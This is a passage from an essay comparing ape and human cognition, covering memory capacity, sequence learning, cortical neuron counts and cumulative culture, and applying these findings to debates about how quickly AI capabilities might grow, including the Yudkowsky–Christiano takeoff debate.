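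One famous result seems to contradict this. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed numerals on a screen, covered them, and had chimpanzees touch their locations in counting order. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu did better than university students when the flash lasted a fifth of a second. If a chimpanzee's short-term memory is better than a person's, it is hard to see how a larger memory could have made people clever.

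Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the chimpanzees had practised for a year, in four weekly sessions of 50 trials each, or about 10,000 trials in all. Even so, the chimpanzees scored 65% with six numerals, against 80% for people, and were generally within the human range with five. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that people who practised could match Ayumu. In the card game where players turn over two cards at a time to find matching pairs, chimpanzees can keep track of fewer than four cards, compared with more than 12 for people. These replies seem sufficient, though Ayumu's results still show that a chimpanzee's memory can look poor on one test and excellent on another.

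### Memory for sequences

The largest gaps appear when the order of events matters. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. A typical experiment rewards a pigeon for pecking after a blue light followed by a yellow one (AB), but not after BA, AA or BB. In a few cases people have done the same task as the animals:

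| Animals | Their training and accuracy | People on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Bengalese and zebra finches | 300–800 trials per sequence, 80–90% correct | 6–8 trials per sequence, 90–98% correct |
| Rhesus macaques | 400 trials per sequence, 70% correct | 30 trials per sequence, 90% correct |
| Pigeons | 1,000 trials per sequence, 85% correct | 25 trials per sequence, over 95% correct |

The animals had no trouble telling the individual lights and sounds apart. In one experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish BAB from AAA with 95% accuracy in about 300 trials, but they made almost no progress in distinguishing BAB from AAB in about 2,000 trials.

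Ghirlanda and colleagues think animals remember a sequence as a set of fading traces with no record of the order. Each stimulus has a trace of strength *m*, which changes at the rate

*m*′ = *r*₁(1 − *m*) while the stimulus is present, and *m*′ = −*r*₂*m* while it is absent,

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ determine how fast the trace builds up and fades. Two sequences are hard to tell apart if they leave similar traces.

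In an example with invented numbers, each appearance of a stimulus closes four fifths of the gap between its trace and full strength, and the trace halves while another stimulus is showing. The traces of A and B are then 0.4 and 0.8 after AB, 0 and 0.96 after BB, 0.8 and 0.4 after BA, and 0.96 and 0 after AA. If each pair is a point on a graph, the distance from AB is 0.43 for BB, 0.57 for BA and 0.98 for AA. An animal learning to respond only to AB should therefore find BB the hardest to reject and AA the easiest, and experiments have found this order. Across 68 sets of data, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9%, though Ghirlanda and colleagues fitted its constants separately to each experiment.

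Cantlon and Piantadosi use these experiments as evidence for their theory, but the results fit it less well than they suggest. Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant difference in learning speed among the animal species, but if capacity rose by degrees, some species should have learned much faster than others. They suspect that only people record the order itself, which sounds more like a difference in kind. However, their collection included only two primate species and no apes.

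In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023), five people averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials, while bonobos could not remember sequences with any precision. The bonobos had still not learned the task after 2,400 trials, according to *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025).

Reindl and colleagues suspected that such tasks are hard partly because the order seems arbitrary, so they designed a task in which the order had a purpose. An experimenter dropped two things into an opaque tube. If a balled-up paper towel went in first, it caught the food that followed. In any other order, the tube ended up without food. A chimpanzee could choose the tube or a smaller reward that was always available. In one version, the experimenter tipped the food out of the tube. In the other, the food came from a separate box, so the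 order still predicted the reward but for no visible reason.

One chimpanzee, Masindi, learned the version with the visible reason after 324 trials. None of the chimpanzees completed the other version, so her result has no direct comparison. The results for children are clearer. They averaged 78% when they could see why the order mattered and 52% when they could not. Without the visible reason, ten-year-olds did no better than three-year-olds. The children had only 12 test trials, but ten-year-olds can remember which of two things came first, so they evidently had not realised that order mattered. Some animals may fail for the same reason.

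In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) answered that one success in 324 trials is still very slow compared with people, and that fading memory traces might explain even that success. Reindl and colleagues accept that a large gap remains, but leave open whether it comes from a special memory for order or from greater general capacity.

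The two explanations may be compatible, because keeping track of order greatly increases how much an animal has to learn. Lind and Jon-And point out that an animal that can perceive *n* different stimuli, and remembers the last *d* of them in order, has to know what to do in *n*ᵈ situations. With ten stimuli, that is ten situations if it remembers one and 10,000 if it remembers four. A short-lived animal could not learn so many responses, so it may do better with vague traces. On this view, people can make use of an exact memory for order because they have enough capacity and a long enough childhood. Nobody has shown that adding capacity to an ape's brain would turn its traces into such a memory.

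### How more memory can reveal a rule

Cantlon and Piantadosi use a computer model of learning to explain how a small increase in capacity could create a new ability. The model looks for the shortest rule that produces whatever it has observed. Take the sequence "abbabbabb". The model has an operation called *pair*, which joins two things, and another called *repeat*, which copies something a given number of times. It can build the sequence in three steps:

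- *pair*(b, b) gives bb
- *pair*(a, bb) gives abb
- *repeat*(abb, 3) gives abbabbabb

The rule is *repeat*(*pair*(a, *pair*(b, b)), 3). If every operation, letter and number counts as one part, the rule has seven parts, so it is shorter than the nine-letter sequence. It is also more useful, because a learner that knows it can predict the next letter. Changing the 3 to 100 makes the rule describe 300 letters, still with seven parts.

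If the learner can hold only the first six letters, "abbabb", the rule still has seven parts, with a 2 in place of the 3, so storing the letters takes less memory. With only "abb", the rule has five parts for three letters. No sequence of three letters or fewer has a rule shorter than itself, because every rule that uses *repeat* has at least three parts (the operation, the thing repeated and the number), and a rule that uses only *pair* is always longer than what it produces. At four letters, *repeat*(a, 4) is shorter than "aaaa". An alternating sequence needs six letters, "ababab", before its rule, *repeat*(*pair*(a, b), 3), is shorter.

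Cantlon and Piantadosi gave their model more operations, including reversal, alternation and recursion, and compared every possible sequence with the shortest rule that would produce it. A learner started to find patterns only when it could hold more than about four or five items in memory. With less memory, even a perfect learner would do best to memorise what it saw, and could not extend it to anything new. It would seem unable to learn rules, even if it had the same operations as a learner that could.

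The threshold depends on the operations and on how one counts. A learner born with an operation for "abb" would need less memory to spot it. A learner can also combine evidence from short examples. Rewards for AA, BB and CC suggest a rule about sameness, although each example has only two items. So four or five items is not a universal threshold, and the model cannot establish that animals have the operations and lack only the memory. It does show that more memory can help a learner do more than memorise.

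Many of the abilities described as uniquely human involve at least four items. The analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms, and a nested pattern such as AABB needs four letters before it differs from a plain sequence like AB. Adults also become worse at analogies when their working memory is occupied, and start matching things by how they look instead of how they are related. Among children aged three to five, the ability to handle several relations at once accounts for 80% of the age-related variation in understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. This finding is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with a wholly separate faculty for understanding minds.

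Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to theorems about computation. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)), where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only regular languages, which are patterns that need a fixed number of memory states. It can check that a string alternates between a and b, but not that a run of a's, however long, is followed by the same number of b's, because that requires counting. With memory that grows faster, it can recognise more patterns. By contrast, a second memory tape does not let a standard computer solve any new problems if its memory was already unlimited.

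The theorems are only an analogy for brains, because they concern memory that grows with the input, and a brain has a fixed size. Strictly speaking, a chimpanzee and a person are both machines with a finite number of states. A person who hears "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" gets lost after two levels of nesting. The two species differ in how far they get before their memory runs out.

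### What is left of the distinction

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon sums up the theory: "Darwin was right" about differences of degree, but these "lead to differences in the kind". Penn and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, said something similar in their reply to Wasserman. Much of the disagreement over "degree" and "kind" is therefore about whether to apply the words to the underlying machinery or to the behaviour.

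Ice at −1°C and water at 1°C differ by two degrees, and one is solid while the other is liquid. This is still a difference in degree, because more heat is all it takes to melt the ice. On the theory of Cantlon and Piantadosi, an ape with more capacity and the chance to learn would similarly come to reason as people do. Penn and colleagues doubt that a larger brain would have this effect on an ape.

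Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues claim in *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin’s-Mistake Debate* that a formal definition of continuity settles the matter in favour of Penn and colleagues. A definition cannot show what extra capacity would do for an ape, though it can settle which word to use. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that researchers still need to test experimentally whether capacity causes these abilities, and that there is no agreed way to measure capacity across species.

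### Counting neurons

Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that information capacity depends largely on neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist, made these much easier to count with a method that dissolves brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, so that a small sample gives the total. These are some of the available estimates:

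| Species | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | about 16 |
| Gorilla | 33 | about 9 |
| Orangutan | – | about 9 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | about 8 |
| Macaques and baboons | – | 1–3 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | – | about 37 |

The cortical figures for the elephant, apes and monkeys are in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), and the totals for apes are in *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015). The human figures come from *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) and are uncertain. That review cites three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex, and within each study some people had at least twice as many as others. The figures for apes are even less certain. The same review puts the cortex's usual share of a mammal's neurons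 at 12 to 25%, but the chimpanzee estimates of 8 billion cortical neurons out of 28 billion in total would make it 29%, so one of them may be wrong.

If the figures are roughly right, people have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) reports that the human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes, and the same proportions of cell types. The human fetus makes the extra neurons at an average rate of almost 3 million an hour. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) adds that people have about as many neurons as expected for a primate of their body size. These findings fit a theory in which evolution added more of the same material.

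The prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and self-control, looks like an exception. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (2014), it makes up 17% of the chimpanzee neocortex and nearly 30% of the human neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cortex. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that this continues a trend that began in an ancestor humans share with other apes, in which the front of the brain grows faster than the rest as the brain gets bigger. Even if they are right, human evolution changed the brain's proportions as well as its size.

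An elephant's brain is about three times as large as a person's, which was once the obvious objection to any theory based on brain size. Neuron counts largely resolve this objection. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* (2021) reports that 97.5% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. An elephant's cortex has twice the volume of a human's but only a third of the neurons.

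In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the usual figure for people. They used a different method, counting cells in thin slices under a microscope and scaling up. Herculano-Houzel has predicted much lower numbers for whales by extrapolating from their hoofed relatives on land. The count is better evidence than the extrapolation, and until someone resolves the disagreement it is unsafe to say that people have the most cortical neurons of any animal.

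A defender of the theory could say that density matters more than number, because signals take longer to cross a large brain with widely spaced neurons. Cantlon and Piantadosi sometimes attribute the human advantage to density, and they also use density to explain why crows, whose neurons are about as densely packed as those of primates, do so well with small brains. But density is hard to square with the human advantage over chimpanzees. If people have twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees in a brain three times the size, their neurons are probably less densely packed.

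It is also possible that pilot whales have great information capacity and use it on things people have not thought to test, such as sound. They have no hands, and they live in water, where they cannot make fire. This explanation would protect the theory, but it would also mean that capacity alone does not lead to science or technology.

Neuron counts do not closely match the learning data either. A chimpanzee has at least two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a macaque or baboon, yet chimpanzees learned the odd-one-out task only about 1.6 times as fast as monkeys. Six-year-old children have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and learned 23 times as fast. If capacity explains both gaps, its effect must have a threshold between apes and people. Otherwise something else, such as teaching and language, must explain part of the difference.

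### From larger brains to larger models

If the theory is right, the first two premises of the argument from animals are roughly true. An engineer who had built a machine with the mind of an ape would need more capacity, but no new principle, to reach a human mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi think evolution may have taken a route similar to that of machine learning. In speech recognition, chess and computer vision, experts built their own knowledge of the subject into programs, but simpler, more general methods with more computing power eventually did better.

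The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If computing power had to grow in proportion, a human-level machine would need three times as much as an ape-level one. In the notation used earlier, *H* = 3*A*, so *H* − *A* = 2*A*, which is not small relative to *A*. AGI would therefore be considerably more expensive to run than an ape-level machine.

The expense might not delay anyone for long, because threefold growth is ordinary in AI. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns during training. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek nearly tripled the size of its model in seven months, from 236 billion parameters in V2 in May 2024 to 671 billion in V3 that December. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing power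 used to train the largest models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate it triples in eight to ten months, whereas the human and chimpanzee lineages have been separate for at least six million years.

DeepSeek's V3 was better than V2, but the improvement did not resemble the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. One reason is that a parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron. A synapse connects two neurons and, like a parameter, sets how strongly one unit affects another. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so a model with a trillion parameters, which is large by published standards, has about 1% as many adjustable connections. A synapse also does more than store one number. And V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given word.

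Computing power is also different from model size, because training a model on ten times as much text takes about ten times as much computing power even if the model stays the same size. A hundredfold increase in computing power might therefore mean a network ten times larger trained on ten times as much text. The extra text has no counterpart in brain size, and its nearest biological equivalent would be a longer childhood.

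Capacity, as Cantlon and Piantadosi use the term, also includes how many items a mind can keep in view at once. Language models have never had the limit they describe. GPT-2 could take in about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) makes the more general point that every animal mind has to work with limited time, a single brain and slow communication, whereas machines need not. A computer in the 1960s could store thousands of items in perfect order but could not do most of what a chimpanzee does. If extra capacity turned apes into people, it did so because apes already had a way of learning about the world that those computers lacked. This fits the argument from animals, since it would mean that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the intelligence of an ape.

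A threefold increase also has no fixed effect on performance. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters. Tripling the parameters therefore removes about 8% of the error (3^−0.076 ≈ 0.92). But a small improvement can have large effects on tasks with many steps. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time.

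Something similar may have happened between apes and people. An animal that usually loses track after two or three steps will almost never finish a task with ten, while its relatives with slightly better memories might finish it often. That would look like a new ability, although no single step was new. We can't use the size of a chimpanzee's brain to work out how large an increase would have the same effect in a machine, because that depends on how reliable the machine already is.

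## Culture as the source of the gap

The human brain reached roughly its present size about 300,000 years ago, but people began to farm only about 12,000 years ago and to write about 5,000 years ago. Brain size alone can't explain that delay. Many psychologists and anthropologists explain it by cumulative culture, knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. In their view, people outdo apes mainly because of what they learn from one another.

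Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who spent two decades comparing children and apes in Leipzig, is the best-known defender of this view. Tomasello (2007) wrote that human thought is different because people can learn through others and work with them, not because they have "more individual brainpower." He and his colleagues call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They think young children have special skills for copying, communicating and guessing what others intend, and use these skills to learn everything else. In their view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

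The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives culture an even larger role in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers copied the local habit of eating a fern called nardoo but left out the steps that make it safe, and they grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Henrich concludes that human cleverness achieves little without inherited know-how. That seems right, but a person can still be cleverer than an ape. King could learn from his hosts, while a chimpanzee in the same camp would probably not have learned to prepare nardoo.

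Henrich also tries to explain why this kind of inheritance is rare. A large brain needs a lot of food, so it is worth having only if there is plenty to learn, which requires earlier generations with brains good enough to build up the knowledge. He speculates that our ancestors got past this problem after they came down from the trees, because life on the ground freed their hands for tools and predators forced them into larger groups, where they could watch one another. From then on, better culture favoured bigger brains, which improved the culture further. This account is compatible with Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, because copying a long procedure takes memory.

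### Apes and two-year-olds on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the cultural hypothesis against the idea that people simply have more general intelligence. If general intelligence makes the difference, children too young for school should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of problem. If the difference is a talent for learning from others, they should beat apes on social problems but not on physical ones.

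The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Each spent three to five hours, over several days, on 16 tasks. In the physical tasks they had to track a hidden reward while it moved, judge which of two amounts was larger, or choose a tool that would work. In the social tasks they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

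| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural hypothesis and none for the other one. The averages fit that reading, but they depend heavily on a few trials. About two thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social problems comes from social learning, which had only three trials. In one, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the toddlers followed the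 example, while the apes tried to bite the tube and break it. Without those three trials, the lead shrinks from 38 points to 20.

The tie on physical problems depends on a single trial, which required fetching a reward with a stick. In that trial, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children, who may just have been clumsy. On the other three causal tasks, such as working out from a noise where the reward was, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. That lead is almost as large as the children's lead on social problems when the copying trials are excluded. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's advantage on these causal tasks and allowed that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli would agree with much of that.

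The chimpanzees were also much older than the children, at ten years on average. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber 2014) compared 48 children with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged two to four. At two, the children and the apes did about equally well on physical problems. By four, the children had moved ahead, while the apes still performed like two-year-olds. The cultural hypothesis predicts this, because by four a child has had two more years of learning from other people. But a brain with greater capacity that matures slowly would produce the same pattern. Raising children without a culture would separate the two explanations, but it would be unethical.

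### Unequal conditions

Frans de Waal told the Los Angeles Times that the toddlers had the advantage of being tested by their own species, and he, Boesch and colleagues followed this up with a letter to *Science*, *Comparing social skills of children and apes* (2008). Leavens, Bard and Hopkins make the fullest case in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2017). They examine nine comparisons of apes with children, including Herrmann's, and find that the two groups always differed in where they took the tests, how they were recruited, what they had learned beforehand and how the experimenters treated them. In most cases they also differed in age.

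One of their examples is about pointing. Other researchers had put toys less than two metres out of reach of one-year-old children, and about half the children pointed from where they were. Apes in the same study had food six metres away, and all of them walked towards it before gesturing. The researchers inferred that only people expect others to understand a gesture made from a distance. Leavens and colleagues then offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the children's distance, and about half gestured without moving closer.

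Upbringing probably matters most. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, and then took a test that involved pointing. In another study that Leavens reanalysed, two of the eight apes, Chantek and Erika, had grown up in a human cultural environment, and they did about as well as the children at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave tests like Herrmann's to apes that people had raised with intensive communication, and the apes scored about as well as two-and-a-half-year-olds.

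In *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), Boesch objected that neither captive chimpanzees nor middle-class Western children represent their species well. Tzeltal children in Mexico, for instance, learn to place objects uphill or downhill before left or right, while Western children learn left and right first. Tomasello and Call (2008) replied that nobody has found cultural differences in basic abilities at very early ages. They added that captive apes seem no less able than wild ones, and that apes raised by people may be more able. But if a human upbringing improves an ape's abilities, some of the children's lead may also come from upbringing, which supports the critics' case.

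Herrmann's team had guarded against some of these problems. The children, like the apes, faced the experimenter through a window, so the difference in setting was smaller than in other studies. The apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, so nervousness probably did not lower their scores. Unequal upbringing could plausibly account for much of the gap in communication (72% against 57%). It less plausibly explains the whole gap in copying (86% against 10%). Even so, Tomasello (2018) says later research required him to soften the conclusion he drew from early experiments, that children imitate what someone does and chimpanzees reproduce only the result.

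It is also unclear what the tests measure. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that baboons and other monkeys scored much like apes on nearly the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens on an adapted version. If the tests can't distinguish chimpanzees from baboons, which have far fewer cortical neurons, equal scores for a chimpanzee and a toddler are weak evidence that the two have equal general intelligence. The chimpanzee and toddler results are therefore weaker evidence against the capacity theory than Herrmann and colleagues thought.

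Culture may even have made animals more intelligent in general. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both lived in similar conditions, the Sumatrans solved problems better. Forss and colleagues argue that species with more chances to learn from others evolve better learning of every kind. In this version of the hypothesis, culture explains people's greater general ability, and the contrast that Herrmann set out to test largely disappears.

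### Culture that builds up in other animals

Few researchers now deny that apes have cultures. Kalan and Tennie come from opposite sides of that dispute, one from field research and the other from work with captive apes. In *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026), they agree that the remaining argument is about which kinds and products of social learning are special to humans. Tennie has long defended the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, which the University of St Andrews' *Do as I do* (2024) summarises. It holds that an ape tradition spreads when several individuals arrive at the same behaviour independently. If so, apes have no traditions that a single ape could not have invented.

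Two studies published in March 2024 challenge the idea that only people can learn what they couldn't invent. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), bees had to open a box of sugar solution by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then pushing a red one. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward by itself. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened any. The experimenters then trained some bees by hiding a temporary reward under the blue tab, which took about two days per bee. Fifteen untrained bees each foraged alongside a trained one for at most 13 hours in total, and five learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the first step.

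Chimpanzees have also learned from others a skill they did not invent on their own. In a 2024 study by van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 66 chimpanzees in two groups had access to a puzzle box that took three steps to open, according to Scimex's *Chimps can learn to solve puzzles by watching each other*. None of them solved it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use* describes a field experiment in which a community of wild chimpanzees did not crack nuts even when researchers supplied stones, although a nearby community cracks them routinely.

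These results make it hard to maintain that only humans can learn from others what they could not invent themselves. But in both experiments people supplied the invention, and nobody has shown that bees or chimpanzees could have built it up step by step. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen calls the chimpanzee experiment "only one study" and says that people are much keener to learn from each other, often adopting behaviour that seems to have no purpose. *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics* (van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues, 2025) describes a behaviour with no practical use that spread among chimpanzees, so this contrast is not absolute.

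Some animal traditions do improve. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began to dip sweet potatoes in a stream to wash off the sand. Within a decade other macaques were washing theirs in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste. Pairs of homing pigeons find better routes if experimenters keep replacing one bird with a newcomer. Such traditions then seem to stop improving. After decades, the macaques had found new ways to wash potatoes but had not developed anything like cooking.

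In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that human culture differs from animal culture mainly in being open-ended. Other species also have cumulative change and accurate transmission, they argue, so neither can explain why human culture is so powerful. Young leafcutter ant queens, for instance, start their own gardens with fungus from their mother's nest. The ants' farming has changed greatly over millions of years, but it has remained fungus farming. Human culture has no such limit, and Morgan and Feldman suggest this is because people can think through long procedures made of smaller goals, each with its own steps, so a new technique can always become part of a longer one.

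Their proposal fits the evidence from 2024 better than the claim that only people can build on what others know. However, open-endedness describes the outcome, and their explanation of it still depends on mental operations, such as holding goals within goals, which resembles recursion and also takes memory. Culture can explain how people came to know so much more than apes, but only if learners are able to keep adding to it.

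### The short path from ape to human

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes human evolution as evidence that ability can increase suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander, reports Yudkowsky's long debate with Paul Christiano, another AI researcher. Yudkowsky argues that for hundreds of millions of years, better brains gave animals slightly better memories or a few more instincts. Then humans developed language, mathematics and nuclear weapons within a few million years. The step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee multiplied the number of neurons by about as much as the step from chimpanzee to human, yet only the second step led to spaceships. Developers might likewise enlarge their models many times with modest results before one enlargement produces a similar jump in ability.

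Alexander puts both steps at about fourfold. The step to humans is smaller than that by the neuron counts given earlier, which if anything strengthens Yudkowsky's point. Alexander also applies the timing of evolution to AI, though without much faith in the conversion. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million since animals became common. If AI progress kept the same proportions, machines would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about 11 months, which is 1.4% of the time between the founding of AI research in the 1950s and 2022.

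The example's main problem is that it merges two changes. Evolution took several million years to produce people who could accumulate culture, and those people took hundreds of thousands more to produce spaceships. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that brains selected for chipping handaxes could eventually build a nuclear plant with "added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". That added technology is culture. The human case is therefore good evidence that a modest biological change can have enormous effects in the long run, but weaker evidence that the effects come quickly.

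Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees' ancestors for skill at science or designing technology, so they never became good at these things, even if only "simple changes" were needed. When circumstances began to reward such skills, the changes evolved quickly. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so its sales leap when it hires one. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expects them to make each simple improvement as soon as they can, which would leave no large leap for later.

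Christiano's reply does little to undermine the argument from animals. If simple changes separate a chimpanzee from a scientist, someone who had built a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities would have little left to do, as the argument concludes. Yudkowsky would also accept this, but he and Christiano disagree about whether developers could have such a machine for long without noticing what it might become.

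Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, asks why no other species took the cultural route if it was so easy, since many animals would benefit from learning what their neighbours know. He offers three possible explanations, with very rough probabilities. He gives 45% to the idea that culture mostly benefits groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals. For example, the first speaker would gain nothing without a listener, and a listener could be lied to. He gives 40% to the idea that culture is of little use to a species without good memory and social skills, and 15% to the idea that cultural skills are complicated and hard to evolve.

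Only the 45% explanation clearly supports Christiano, because on that account evolution was neglecting something that would have been useful all along. If culture pays off only above some level of ability, developers might meet the same threshold. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately skills pass between learners. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts on average

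1/(1 − *p*) generations,

which is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Suppose that someone improves a skill about once every 15 generations. At 90% accuracy the skill will, on average, die out before anyone improves it, and at 95% it will last long enough. A small gain in copying can therefore turn a culture that stands still into one that grows.

However, the formula treats all skills alike. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a boat, so a species that slowly became better at copying would retain simple skills before harder ones. Its culture might then grow fairly smoothly, even though each skill had a threshold. The 2024 studies of bees and chimpanzees suggest that animals can develop some culture without developing much, which is consistent with either a threshold or gradual growth. They also make it less likely that human-like culture is rare because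 other animals can't learn socially at all.

A defender of Christiano can answer Ngo that evolution selected for surviving offspring, not culture, so its failure to produce culture in most species is no guide to what engineers will miss when they are looking for it. That is a fair reply, but engineers don't always optimize directly for usefulness either. A language model's first and longest stage of training rewards it for predicting text, and much of its usefulness is a by-product. Researchers also overlook things. Ngo points out that most of the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* (1969), a book about the limits of simple networks. Christiano's argument gives reason to think that engineers are less likely than evolution to miss a large improvement for a long time, but it doesn't rule that out.

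### Can the step into culture happen twice?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks the comparison between apes and people misleads those who expect AI to surpass people in the same way. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he describes the gap as two steps from zero to one, in which people went from having no symbolic language to having science, and from having no cumulative technology to having power stations and libraries. Nobody can take either step again. Physicists, for example, already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer mind could only predict them a little better.

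Vinding also argues that these steps came from exchange between many brains over thousands of years, so we should not expect an improved "brain" in one machine to reproduce them. This is a good objection to the idea of a single clever system suddenly outclassing civilisation. The argument also fits the long delay between the appearance of modern brains and modern technology.

His claim that the step cannot be repeated is weaker. If macaques and pigeons have a little cumulative culture, the step did not start from zero. People differ from them by having vastly more, and vastly more again might make another large difference. Steps from zero to one are also easy to find in hindsight. A forager 20,000 years ago, before writing and experimental science, could have said that people already had speech and tools, so everything to come would be refinement.

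Machines may also be able to pass on knowledge in a way no culture has. A contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert from scratch, whereas an AI system could copy itself in seconds or minutes. By the formula above, a skill that passes between copies with no errors never dies out. It is hard to judge whether this would matter as much as the origin of culture.

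Vinding is more convincing when he says that people could understand a superior mind better than chimpanzees understand people. We have physics, economics and game theory, which apply to any mind that needs energy or has rivals. But such understanding has limits. A chess player can know every rule, and know that the world champion will win, without being able to predict the champion's next move.

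### When the culture comes with the training data

Henrich's trap does not apply to language models. Early humans faced little selection pressure for better learning while there was little to learn, and they accumulated little knowledge while they learned badly. Developers can train a model on the books, articles and programs that people have already written, so any improvement in its ability to use them is useful immediately. This favours Christiano's view that progress will be steady. The contributor who called the internet a "culture overhang" for language models doubted that the same program would have achieved much in 1950, even with enough computing power, because there was no internet to train it on.

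In the notation used earlier, inherited culture lowers *H*, the difficulty of building AGI, much more than it lowers *A*, the difficulty of building animal-level AI. People have written a great deal about law and chemistry but very little about how to balance on a branch, since animals don't learn that from books and people can't put most of it into words. A machine might therefore acquire some human abilities more easily than animal ones, and *H* − *A* could be small, or even negative for particular tasks, for reasons unrelated to Darwin's claim.

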